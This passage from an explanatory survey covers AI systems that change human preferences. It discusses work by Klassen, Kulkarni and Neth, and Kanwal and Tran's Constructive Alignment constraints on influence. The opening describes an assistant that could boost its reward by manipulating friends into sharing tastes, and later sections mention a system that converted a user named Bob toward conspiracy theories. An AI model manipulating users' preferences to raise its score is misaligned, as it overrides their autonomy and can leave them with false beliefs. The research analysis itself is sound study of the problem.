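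This is a sensible way to share out dinners between people whose tastes stay the same. But Klassen and colleagues point out that a group might be easier to please if its members wanted similar things, so an AI system could gain by manipulating them. In the example with two friends, if the assistant could persuade both to love the same food from the start, every dinner would suit them both. The score would rise to 10 × 10 × 20 × 20 = 40,000, or 16 times the score for taking turns.

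Kulkarni and Neth (2020), in *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, model collective decisions that change what people want. In their model, the state is everyone's current utilities and each action is a choice for the whole group. They prove that if the reward function meets four conditions, it must rank options by the sum of people's current utilities. The conditions are that it ranks an option higher if everyone prefers it, ranks any two options independently of the others, compares options using only differences in utility measured in a common unit, and counts everyone equally.

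A planner who maximizes this reward over the long run may still reject an option that everyone prefers. Suppose each member of a language class values a term of watching films at 5 and a term of grammar drills at 4. Films don't change their tastes, but after one term of drills they will value drills at 8. Over three terms, films yield 15 per person and drills yield 4 + 8 + 8 = 20, so the planner chooses drills even though everyone initially prefers films.

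Earlier work by Parkes and Procaccia requires the planner to respect unanimous preferences at every step. Kulkarni and Neth reply that this requirement isn't compelling when the aim is long-run welfare. The language class example supports them, since education often works this way. But if the drills were propaganda that people learned to enjoy, the numbers could be the same, and the planner would be converting a whole population as the system converted Bob. A rule that protects unanimous current preferences would prevent the propaganda but also the drills.

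### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran's 2026 proposal, Constructive Alignment, accepts that AI systems will influence people and tries to limit how. It builds on the DR-MDP but separates a person's beliefs from her preferences, and the system's actions from how its designers have it present information and options. The system should pursue its best estimate of the person's well-being, subject to five constraints.

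Inner coherence limits the conflict between the user's momentary wants, goals, identity and values. Reflective endorsement requires that she not reject what happened when she looks back on it. Bounded influence limits how far the system moves her preferences, and epistemic integrity requires that it not worsen factual errors that shape them. The last constraint, empowerment, requires the system to keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

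Together these constraints could distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, which their reward functions alone could not. Requiring reflective endorsement wouldn't protect Bob, because he would endorse his conversion once it had happened. But if the conspiracy theories are false, showing them to him violates epistemic integrity. A system can nudge Diana to exercise without giving her any false beliefs.

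The constraint on influence compares the person with a baseline, such as how she would have developed with minimal intervention:

gap(t) = distance between her expected preferences at time t with the system and under the baseline

The gaps must add up to at most a total budget B, and no single gap may exceed a limit δ. Kanwal and Tran intend δ to control the speed of change, but as written it limits only the size of each gap. Suppose δ is 10 points on a scale of how blunt a user likes her feedback. The rule allows a gap that jumps to nine points in the first week, but a gap that grows by one point a week breaks the limit in the eleventh week. To control speed, the rule would have to limit how much the gap grows from one week to the next.

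Comparing expected preferences can also hide influence. If a system is equally likely to push a user 20 points towards bluntness or 20 points towards gentleness, her expected preference does not change and the gap is zero. A measure based on the whole range of likely outcomes would detect the influence.

The choice of baseline matters most for adaptive preferences. If the baseline is no intervention, the user who has given up on medical explanations counts as wanting brief answers, and reviving her interest would use up some of the assistant's influence budget. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that this baseline is unsuitable when existing preferences reflect harms such as discrimination or addiction, and suggest a human tutor as a possible baseline in education. They leave the choice of baseline, the distance measure and all the limits to future work, and have not tested the constraints on users.
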